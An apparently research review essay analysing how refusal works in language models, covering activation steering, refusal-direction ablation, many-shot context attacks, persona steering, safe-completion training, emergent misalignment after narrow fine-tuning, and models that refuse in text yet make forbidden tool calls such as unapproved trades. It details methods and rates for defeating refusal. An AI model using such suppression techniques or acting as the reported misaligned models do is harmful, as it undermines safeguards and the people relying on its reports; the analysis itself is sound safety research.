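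*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost never produces an activation that a prompt could also produce. The set of possible prompts is countable, and each prompt gives one fixed set of activations, so prompts can produce only countably many points in a continuous space. An activation shifted along a steering direction will almost certainly not match any of them. The proof does not rule out near matches that might affect the model in much the same way.

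Mishra and colleagues compared two ways of reducing refusal, which were adding examples to the prompt and steering the model's activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, they placed up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new one. With more examples, the model refused less often, but its activations moved further from those that steering produces. This suggests that context and steering reduce refusal through different internal mechanisms, though a longer prompt would probably move the activations to some extent anyway. They also tested a version of Llama 3 8B that had received extra training to resist changes to its activations. It never complied when they supplied an agreeable first word for its response, but it stopped refusing 91% of harmful requests when they steered it.

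### Non-refusals that contain no help

The ablation curve and the context test also used different scoring. The curve used phrase matching, which counts a reply as compliance if its opening contains no stock refusal phrase. The context test first used phrase matching too, but later used the content judge because many of the apparently compliant replies disclosed none of the requested information. For example, a model might reply that the document doesn't provide that information, which phrase matching counts as compliance because the model doesn't apologise.

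Phrase matching gave a rate about 18 times as high as the judge's. If the judged rate was 2%, the phrase-matching rate would be about 36%, not far below the 45% that a one-third ablation produced on the same kind of score. This estimate is rough because the 18-fold figure pools several contexts and models. But it suggests that context and ablation differed more in what the model wrote instead of refusing than in how often it stopped refusing. The author read replies from the fully ablated Gemma 2 2B and found real harmful content, whereas most of the non-refusals under added context were deflections.

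The judge, itself a safety-trained language model, has the opposite bias and tended not to label harmful replies as harmful. It labeled much less of the ablated Gemma 2 2B's output harmful than phrase matching did, although the author had read the output and confirmed that the model was giving harmful help. The author therefore treats the phrase-matching estimate as an upper limit on harmful output and the judge's estimate as a lower limit.

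Neither limit is strict. Kwon read replies from small chat models and found that some warned that an act was illegal and then explained how to do it. A phrase list that treats such warnings as refusals would miss these replies, so even phrase matching can undercount harmful replies. Still, undercounting is unlikely to explain the result, because the judge would have to miss about 19 of every 20 harmful replies to turn a true rate of 45% into a judged rate of 2.4%.

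Specialised classifiers make similar mistakes. Chang and colleagues used WildGuard, a model that labels replies as refusals or non-refusals. It gave their models an average non-refusal rate of 52.8% on adversarial prompts. After auditing its labels, they found that it had missed many refusals and lowered the estimate to 27.8%.

A different error occurs when a model writes incoherent text, which is counted as a non-refusal because it contains no refusal phrase. In the July preprint, adding the refusal direction to Qwen 2.5 3B at moderate doses made the model refuse harmless requests, but a much higher dose made it write incoherent text. Because this text counted as non-refusal, the author had at first concluded from a single fixed dose that adding the direction didn't work in Qwen.

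The contrast between ablation and context is therefore less clear than it appears from the headline numbers. As in the snake and acid studies that Orne and Evans criticised, the two conditions differ in several ways. A fair comparison would require measuring the signal at every layer under both interventions and scoring all the replies with the same content judge.

### Is a drop in the signal necessary?

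The paper concludes that a collapse of the refusal signal is necessary but not sufficient for harmful output. The data support the claim that it is not sufficient, at least for the layer and token measured. The signal often fell without any harmful output, including under the two kinds of context that lowered it most.

If a drop in the refusal signal is necessary for harmful output, harmful output should never occur without one. Testing this requires a reasonable number of harmful replies, but the experiment produced only one or two per model. If the signal fell in 90% of the pairs but had no connection with harmful output, two harmful replies would both come from pairs with a drop 81% of the time, so that result would be almost no evidence that the drop is necessary.

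The ablation results show that a model needs the refusal direction to refuse. But a model might still give harmful help without losing that direction, because something later in the network could override the signal while it stays high.

Chua and colleagues compared three kinds of context that attackers use against refusal. One lowered the refusal signal on the prompt but left the harm signal intact, and another lowered both. The third lowered the harm signal and left the refusal signal active, but still defeated refusal. Defeating refusal therefore does not always require a low refusal signal on the prompt, although it might for particular models or contexts.

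### Why did so little harmful output follow?

Although the refusal direction as a whole isn't a pure read-out, the signal at one token of the prompt still could be. It might reflect how the model has interpreted the request so far, while later layers or tokens determine the reply. *Recognition-Gated Workspace Steering* (2026) gives this idea a little support. Steering a 4-billion-parameter model along a refusal direction left the attack success rate at 25%, but the same signal could be used to detect attacks in two of four model families. The steering might have failed only because its strength or layer was wrong, as happened at first in Qwen.

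Chang and colleagues' results count against the signal being a read-out at the layer and token where their edits worked. In one model, they lowered the signal by two standard deviations on every prompt, and the non-refusal rate rose from 48% to 74%. When they raised it by the same amount, the rate fell to 21%. The rate changed at every step in between, with no sudden jump. When they transferred signals between models, the changes were also mostly smaller than one standard deviation, so the signal affects refusal at ordinary strengths and not only when researchers delete it.

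With a gradual effect, a partial drop could plausibly explain many of the cases in which the model kept refusing. After a 34% drop, about two thirds of the signal remains, which may be enough to cause a refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar partial drops in a Llama 3 8B model that its researchers had trained to use several refusal directions. Adversarial contexts lowered the signal along each of the first five directions by 10% to 58%.

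Backup routes could also keep a model refusing. In the same Llama model, three of the directions each cut compliance to below 10% when added alone. That model was specially trained to spread refusal out, so the result shows that backups are possible, but not that ordinary models have them. The July preprint offers more direct evidence. In Gemma 2 2B, it identifies a single feature at right angles to the refusal direction, and ablating that feature also ended refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the refusal direction worked less well, and no single layer accounted for refusal. The preprint interprets this as a sign of redundancy across layers.

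Backups can't be the full explanation in Gemma 2 2B, because removing one direction throughout the network produced 90% compliance. Any backup in this model must either depend on the same direction at other layers or tokens, or be too weak to cause refusal alone. If it depends on the direction elsewhere, ablation would disable it but context might not, which would help explain why the two interventions had such different effects.

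The signal might also recover during the reply. In one kind of context, Chua and colleagues found that it was low on the prompt but rose strongly while the model was writing its reply. In their successful attacks, the rise came too late to stop the harmful answer. In other cases, a similar recovery might lead the model to refuse or change course after an agreeable opening. The July preprint measured the signal only on the prompt, so it can't show whether the signal recovered.

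A partial drop, a backup or a recovery could explain why a model kept refusing, but not easily why it sometimes deflected, neither refusing nor helping. Added context changes the task as well as the refusal signal. If a request appears inside a document, commenting on the document may be a more natural reply than answering the request. Mishra and colleagues give a similar example, in which Llama 3.2 1B, after 64 example exchanges, responded to a request for a hacking program with a plan to promote secure networks on social media. A score based on matching refusal phrases would count that response as a successful attack.

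A general lack of ability probably doesn't explain why Gemma 2 2B didn't help, because the same model gave harmful help after ablation. It may still have been unable to help if the context made the request hard to find or follow. Small models are especially likely to lose track of a request among many examples or inside a long document.

The competition account easily explains deflection, because context can weaken refusal and strengthen a third kind of reply at the same time. On the separate-monitor account, the context would have to both weaken the monitor and redirect the part of the model that generates the reply. This is possible, since that part also processes the context. The result would be stronger evidence against a monitor if the measurements showed that the context had disabled the refusal signal everywhere, but they don't.

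### Steering towards a compliant character

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports a much larger loss of refusal. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards a compliant character at layer 20 reduced its refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%.

The researchers used two safety classifiers, StrongREJECT and Llama Guard, to sort the non-refusals. They called a reply a "bypass" if at least one classifier flagged it as harmful, and "degenerate" if neither did. Steering produced 42.2% bypasses and 56.2% degenerate replies. They also asked GPT-4o to score how much harmful information each reply leaked, from 0 for none to 3 for several details that would materially help.

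The main results for Llama were as follows. "Removed" means that the researchers ablated the character direction at that layer while they were steering.

| Condition | Refused | Bypass | Degenerate | Llama Guard: unsafe | StrongREJECT average (0 to 1) | Leakage average (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.013 | 0.05 |
| Steering only | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 41.9% | 0.070 | 0.61 |
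| Removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 46.0% | 52.1% | 46.3% | 0.068 | 0.64 |
| Removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.017 | 0.07 |
| Removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 10.2% | 0.060 | 0.29 |
| Removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 18.8% | 0.099 | 0.54 |
| Random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% | 44.1% | 0.073 | 0.59 |
| Refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% | 98.1% | 0.008 | 0.01 |
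| Refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% | 53.7% | 0.023 | 0.22 |

The 42% probably overstates how often steering led to harmful output. Most of it comes from Llama Guard. StrongREJECT flagged a reply only if it scored above 0.5, and the average score was 0.07, so it can have flagged no more than 14% of replies. The leakage score averaged 0.61, so no more than about 30% of replies can have reached 2, the level for at least one significant practical detail. Both shares could be well below these limits.

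The judges' verdicts differ most when the researchers also added the refusal direction at layer 14. Llama Guard flagged 98.1% of these replies as unsafe, while the other two judges rated almost none of them harmful. Because one flag is enough, 95.8% still count as bypasses. Llama Guard processes the request along with the reply, so its flags may reflect the request when the reply was unclear.

Llama Guard also seems to have flagged refusals as unsafe. When the researchers added the refusal direction at layers 22 and 24, it labelled 53.7% of replies unsafe, but only 24.6% were bypasses. The other 29% contained a refusal phrase. Some of these replies may have begun with an apology and then helped, but the low leakage score suggests this wasn't common.

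"Degenerate" is a misleading name for the remaining replies. The researchers describe them as typically incoherent or off-topic, but the category includes every non-refusal that neither classifier flagged. A vague answer, safe advice or an unusually worded refusal would also count. Without any steering, 25.9% of replies from Qwen 2.5 7B, the other model in the study, fell into this category, and a normal chat model is unlikely to write nonsense in response to a quarter of harmful requests. The steered Llama also answered all 50 harmless test questions coherently. Steering may have damaged its answers to harmful requests specifically, but some of the 56% were probably coherent replies that gave no harmful help.

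The scores also have technical weaknesses. The 150-token limit on replies left little room for detailed instructions. In Qwen, steering gave an average StrongREJECT score of 0.207, but also removing a random direction reduced it to 0.054, even though refusals, Llama Guard flags and leakage hardly changed. Removing a random direction shouldn't change one measure so much and the others so little, so either the StrongREJECT score is unstable or one of the figures is wrong.

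### Undoing the character steering

The researchers steered the model by adding the character direction at layer 20. Removing the direction at the same layer restored refusal to 96.8%, almost the original level, because the software removed it before any later layer could use it. The removal only cancelled the steering, so this result provides little information about how character affects refusal, although it is the study's strongest evidence for the role of character. Removing the direction at layer 18 had no effect because the steering came two layers later.

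Layers 22 and 24 are more informative because by then the added direction could have affected other parts of the activation. In Llama, removing the character direction at layer 22 restored refusal to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. Most of the steering's effect on refusal therefore still depended on the character direction at that layer. Removing it at layer 24 restored refusal only to 49.8%, so about half of the effect had already passed into other directions or computations.

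Qwen shows a similar change over fewer layers. Its refusal rate was 69.0% without steering and 31.9% with it. Removing the character direction at layer 22 raised the rate to 75.7%, but removing it at layer 24 raised the rate only to 38.3%. Both models seem to convert the character signal into a change in the reply within a few layers.

The researchers conclude that character acts after the model has computed a refusal. Their design largely guarantees this result for the prompt's tokens, because steering at layer 20 can't change how earlier layers process them. The experiment shows that a late intervention can stop a refusal the model was about to make. A character set by the user's prompt would affect processing from the first layer and might work differently.

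The character direction may also overlap with refusal. The researchers found it by contrasting instructions to give full, factual answers with instructions to withhold information, deflect and refuse, so much of the difference between the two sets is whether the model is told to answer or refuse. The compliant "character" could be another of the several refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues describe, which would make the study weaker evidence for the role account. A better test would use a character whose description doesn't mention answering or refusing.

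Even with these problems, the gap between lost refusals and harmful output is large. Steering lowered Llama's refusal rate by 96 percentage points but raised its bypass rate by only 41, and that count probably overstates the bypasses. If refusal were a separate monitor blocking a model that would otherwise help fully, suppressing it should have produced more harmful output. But the steering changed the activations directly, at a strength the researchers chose, and may also have made the model write worse. Its perfect coherence on harmless questions doesn't rule this out, because those questions were easy, such as naming a capital city, and didn't test whether it could still write detailed answers to difficult requests.

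### When suppression does release harmful output

Ablation more often leaves the output coherent. Chang and colleagues ablated a refusal direction in twelve of their small models, and the average non-refusal rate on plainly worded harmful requests rose from 26% to 94%. Ablating a random direction changed the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. No more than 0.5% of any model's samples on these requests were incoherent or impossible to score. However, WildGuard's label records only whether a model refused, so it doesn't show whether a model with only 1 billion parameters gave useful answers.

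The replies from Gemma 2 2B are better evidence, because the author read them and found real compliance. Arditi and colleagues also found unsafe replies after ablation, and Ouro gave harmful help when run with fewer passes. So at least some models retain the ability to give harmful help and do so when refusal weakens, as we would expect if refusal were a separate monitor.

Context can also elicit harmful answers. Kwon gave small chat models an agreeable opening and read their replies to 50 harmful requests per model, using fixed rules to identify repetition and deflection. The non-refusals were overwhelmingly coherent and harmful, so the low rate in the July preprint can't be a general property of text-based interventions. An agreeable opening leads the model directly to an answer, whereas a document or a long series of examples gives it other things to respond to.

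Kwon then partly restored the harm representation while leaving the opening in place. Some replies returned to refusal, and the borderline ones that still didn't refuse were mostly deflections, such as a guide that kept the requested title but left out the dangerous content. With the information about harm only partly restored, the models therefore produced replies between helping and refusing. This would be expected if several kinds of reply compete and information about harm affects which one the model produces. A monitor could produce the same pattern, but it would have to change what the model writes as well as control whether it is blocked.

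## Can a model be safe without refusing, or harmful while it still refuses?

Models that stop refusing often still don't give harmful help, so refusing and writing safe replies may be partly independent. To show a double dissociation, researchers would need one manipulation that reduces refusal while replies stay safe, and another that makes replies harmful while the model keeps refusing. They have looked for safety without refusal in replies to people in distress and in an OpenAI training method. They have found harm despite refusal in models trained on insecure code and in models that can use tools.

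### Replies to people disclosing suicidal thoughts

Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts usually wants support, and a refusal can leave them without it. *Risk and Refusal* gave eight models 1,504 posts from a Reddit peer-support forum and 1,743 posts from two other social-media datasets. In some conditions the models also received labels describing the post, a protocol written by clinicians, or both. Under the protocol, the models were supposed to acknowledge the distress, check the person's immediate safety and help the person reach human support.

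GPT-5 nano judged the replies. It counted a reply as a refusal if the reply declined outright, only referred the person elsewhere, or otherwise failed to engage. It also checked for 29 faults, such as inattention, inaccurate information and uncritical agreement, and a reply with any of them counted as "risky".

Without labels or protocol, Phi-4-mini refused 20.9% to 28.4% of posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 9.5% to 18.9%. GPT-4o-mini refused at most 7%, and the other five models rarely refused. Depending on the model, 17.8% to 63.9% of replies to the Reddit posts were risky.

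The labels made models more willing to engage but no safer. On the Reddit posts, Llama's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its risky replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Risk rose significantly in four of the eight models on this dataset and fell significantly in none. On posts from X, Gemma 3 27B's rate of inattentive replies fell from 11.9% to 6.2%, but its rate of replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The inaccuracies included irrelevant support services and inappropriate advice to escalate.

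The protocol worked much better. On its own, it significantly reduced risk in 22 of the 24 model-dataset combinations and also reduced refusal in the models that refused most. With the labels added, risk fell in all 24, to between 1.9% and 6.6%.

The researchers then tested whether these refusals depend on the same direction as refusals of harmful requests. They derived a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, none of them about suicide or self-harm. This direction still predicted which disclosures Phi-4-mini and Llama would refuse, with scores from 0.73 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. They also measured how much the protocol lowered the refusal signal, so that they could lower it by the same amount without the protocol or raise it again with the protocol in place. The results below are for Reddit posts, in samples that include every post the model had refused.

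| Condition | Phi-4-mini: refused | Phi-4-mini: named the suicide risk | Phi-4-mini: risky | Llama: refused | Llama: named the suicide risk | Llama: risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protocol | 35.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% | 34.0% | 73.7% | 48.2% |
| Refusal direction ablated | 18.6% | 38.4% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 52.6% | 71.9% |
| Random direction ablated | 31.4% | 51.9% | 47.8% | 30.9% | 74.5% | 46.4% |
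| Signal lowered as the protocol lowers it | 15.2% | 50.0% | 57.4% | 14.9% | 61.6% | 57.5% |
| Protocol and labels | 1.7% | 100% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 100% | 2.8% |
| Protocol and labels, signal raised again | 10.5% | 99.8% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 100% | 2.1% |

Ablating the refusal direction reduced refusal in both models, so the direction contributes to these refusals. It also made the models less likely to mention suicide and increased risky replies in five of the six model-dataset combinations. Some increase is unsurprising, because a full reply can contain more faults than a short refusal.

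Raising the signal again gave the clearest separation between refusing and replying safely. On one of the other datasets, it increased Phi-4-mini's refusals under the protocol from 18.5% to 47.0%, above the 37.4% without the protocol. Yet only 9.6% of the replies were risky, compared with 35.3% without the protocol. The protocol had therefore improved what the model wrote even when the model refused often. The Llama results don't support the same conclusion about the direction. Raising the signal didn't restore Llama's refusals, and random shifts of the same size reduced refusal about as much as lowering the signal did.

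The protocol's instructions cover much of what the 29-item check scores, so part of the improvement comes from models following instructions. The judge's scores also can't show whether a reply would help a person in crisis. The results still show that a model can refuse less and reply more safely by this measure, and that removing refusal doesn't produce the safer reply.

### Rewarding safe and useful answers

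OpenAI built a similar idea into training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness of training models either to comply or to refuse. o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks but refused a blunter request for the same information. Its response depended on the apparent intent of the question, although the danger was in the answer.

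Safe-completion training scores the answer. Each reply gets a score from 0 to 1 for safety, s, and another for helpfulness, h, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a detailed dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Multiplying the two gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.1, while a safe overview with useful alternatives might get 0.6. The model gets the highest reward by helping as much as it safely can. Before it is trained on this reward, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal with an explanation and an alternative.

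Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to give safe completions and one to refuse, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. It was about as safe on the rest, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit acts. On malicious requests, its safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of its replies safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

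GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5 is also more capable, so the difference can't all be credited to the training method. Its unsafe replies were also less harmful. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of them posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The gain on malicious requests may come mostly from better refusals, which would weaken it as evidence of safety without refusal. On the helpfulness scale, a bare refusal scores 1, but a partial answer and a refusal with good alternatives can both score 3. Some later work has the same limitation. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives, but its own method leaves the boundary between refusing and answering unchanged and changes only how the reply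 reads.

### Harmful answers from models that still refuse

Betley and colleagues (2025; later version in *Nature*, January 2026) found that narrow training can make a model harmful in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. The model still declined many harmful requests, so the training had not simply removed refusal.

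The apparent purpose of the training data seems to matter. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that emergent misalignment did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the effect to an internal feature for a toxic character, as the role account would predict. It also produced emergent misalignment in models that had never had safety training and so had little trained refusal to lose. Training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the misalignment.

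The best source of figures on refusal across many models is *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets, such as incorrect financial advice, and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out items from the same field as the training data. Their score is the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible rise, so an increase from 20% of replies to 44% scores 0.24/0.80, or 0.3.

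| Model | Average rise in bad behaviour | Change in refusal (points) | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.3 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −4.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | −2.8 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | +3.8 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | −1.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

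Gemma 3 12B is the clearest case because it behaved worse while refusing slightly more often, and it lost no general ability. In Ministral, some of the rise in bad behavior may come from lost ability. By contrast, *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training models to comply cut refusal by 62.3% in ordinary chat models and by 45.3% in reasoning models.

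The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ. Many of Domingues and colleagues' items also test for false statements or flattery, where models have little reason to refuse, so a larger drop in refusal on plainly dangerous requests might not show up in the average.

Emergent misalignment is also less dependable than first reported. After training on insecure code, the eight models averaged 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, though the training did increase discrimination on the wider test. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle and suggests it may partly reflect the datasets and scoring. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that switching questions between an advice format and a coding format greatly reduced it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that after some common remedies, the misalignment remains but appears only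 when a cue in the context triggers it.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model connected to tools can do harm without writing anything harmful to the user. It might change a student's grade or fetch a patient's record through a tool call, a structured command that other software carries out. If a single monitor judged requests and blocked all output in response to harmful ones, it should stop forbidden tool calls as reliably as forbidden answers.

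In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. The models received each of the 384 harmful requests once as ordinary chat and once with tools available. The researchers used fixed rules to check the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as making a trade without the required approval. For the requests a model had refused in chat, they counted how often it made a forbidden call when it had tools.

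They also measured a refusal signal just before the model replied. The signal was lower with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and a lower signal predicted a forbidden call in all five. To test whether the drop caused the calls, they restored the signal to its chat level. The last two columns show how many forbidden calls this prevented and how many it turned into permitted calls.

| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call after refusing in chat | Forbidden calls prevented by restoring the signal | Replaced by a permitted call |
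|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 24% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 20% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 13% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 90% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 34% | 6% |

A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted its actions. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen then made forbidden calls more than twice as often. Command R made few forbidden calls mostly because it rarely used tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Restoring the signal mainly stopped models from making calls, and 80% to 96% of the calls they still made were unsafe.

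The measurements of the signal have two weaknesses. Ablating the direction should reduce refusal in chat, but it raised refusal from 78% to 94% in Qwen and from 66% to 100% in Gemma. The direction may not produce refusal at all in those two models, so their results are weak evidence about what happens when a real refusal signal drops. The requests with tools were also worded differently from those without, because they named the tools to use.

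Gupta and colleagues compared separate conversations, but a model can also refuse in writing and make a forbidden tool call in the same conversation. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models from early 2026. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call alongside 211 of its 266 written refusals (79.3%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 7.2%. Instructions that stressed safety lowered the rates to between 1.0% and 31.3%, depending on the model.

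However, Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last message, after all the calls had finished, so some models may have fetched the data, recognised the problem and then declined to pass it on. Such a late refusal differs from one that fails to stop an action the model takes at the same time.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found that a model can refuse a harmful request and still act on it in the same turn. Seven open models could fetch a web page that would help with a harmful request. In 33.6% of the turns where they fetched it, they also wrote a refusal. Fetching a page does little harm in itself, but on average the models gave a harmful reply after 74.5% of fetches.

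Nawal and colleagues then trained the models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none of which included tool calls. In three models, tool calls on harmful requests fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, while the models still made at least 94.9% of harmless calls. The other four made fewer harmless calls or produced broken ones, and each model had only one training run. Where the training worked, written refusals also reduced harmful tool calls, so refusing in words and refusing in action can't be wholly separate.

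In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful tasks as conversation and as tool use. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower with tools, and the largest drop was in Llama 3.1 8B, from 94.1% to 9.6%. Much of the drop appeared as soon as the models could see the tools, even when they were instructed to reply in prose. One possible explanation is that tools raise the amount of harm needed to trigger a refusal.

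Models still represented harm in the tool setting, where a harm direction from conversation separated harmful from harmless requests with scores from 0.76 to 0.91. But at the same level on that direction, models were less likely to refuse with tools than in conversation, especially for requests they represented as less harmful. A monitor with a stricter threshold for conversation could explain this. Competition between refusing and using the tool could also explain it, if a visible tool makes tool use more likely.

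### Separate modules or different ways of writing a reply?

The protocol lowered refusal and made replies safer, while narrow training made replies worse with little change in refusal. Refusal and safe content can apparently vary separately, but this isn't a double dissociation because the two results come from different experiments that define safety differently. A safe reply to someone in distress is attentive and accurate, whereas a safe reply to a request for weapon instructions leaves them out. The protocol also changed the model's task rather than impairing one of its parts.

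Orgad and colleagues removed the weights for refusing and, separately, the weights for harmful answers from the same models. Each ability largely survived the loss of the other. They could not isolate factual knowledge in the same way, so their method doesn't make every ability look separate. The weights for harmful answers were spread over more layers than those for refusal. Removing the weights for harmful answers did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to ordinary questions, but removing a different small set before fine-tuning reduced it. These answers therefore depend on partly different weights from harmful answers to harmful requests.

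Plaut's objection still applies, because his reading network also showed opposite deficits without having separate modules. Orgad and colleagues looked for weights that the model uses unevenly. Rodríguez and colleagues picked neurons that contributed more to the harm representation in one setting than in the other. In all seven models where they tested this, removing each group of neurons did more damage in the setting where it contributed more, but attention heads showed no consistent pattern. Any network that uses its parts unevenly could give such results, including one in which refusing and complying compete.

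Training can also separate refusal from the ability to produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo 3 7B and could impair harmful answers independently of refusal only in versions from the stage that trained the model to prefer better replies onward. The model may have learned to use different weights for replies that developers reward and replies that they discourage, without forming a separate monitor.

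A monitor that only allows or blocks replies can't explain the protocol's effect, because the protocol changed the content of the replies. Safe-completion training also works on content, by rewarding a model for what it includes and leaves out. A model could have a monitor as well, but the monitor would provide only part of its safety. The model might still answer carefully without the monitor, and a monitor would not stop a badly trained model from giving harmful advice in reply to an innocent question.
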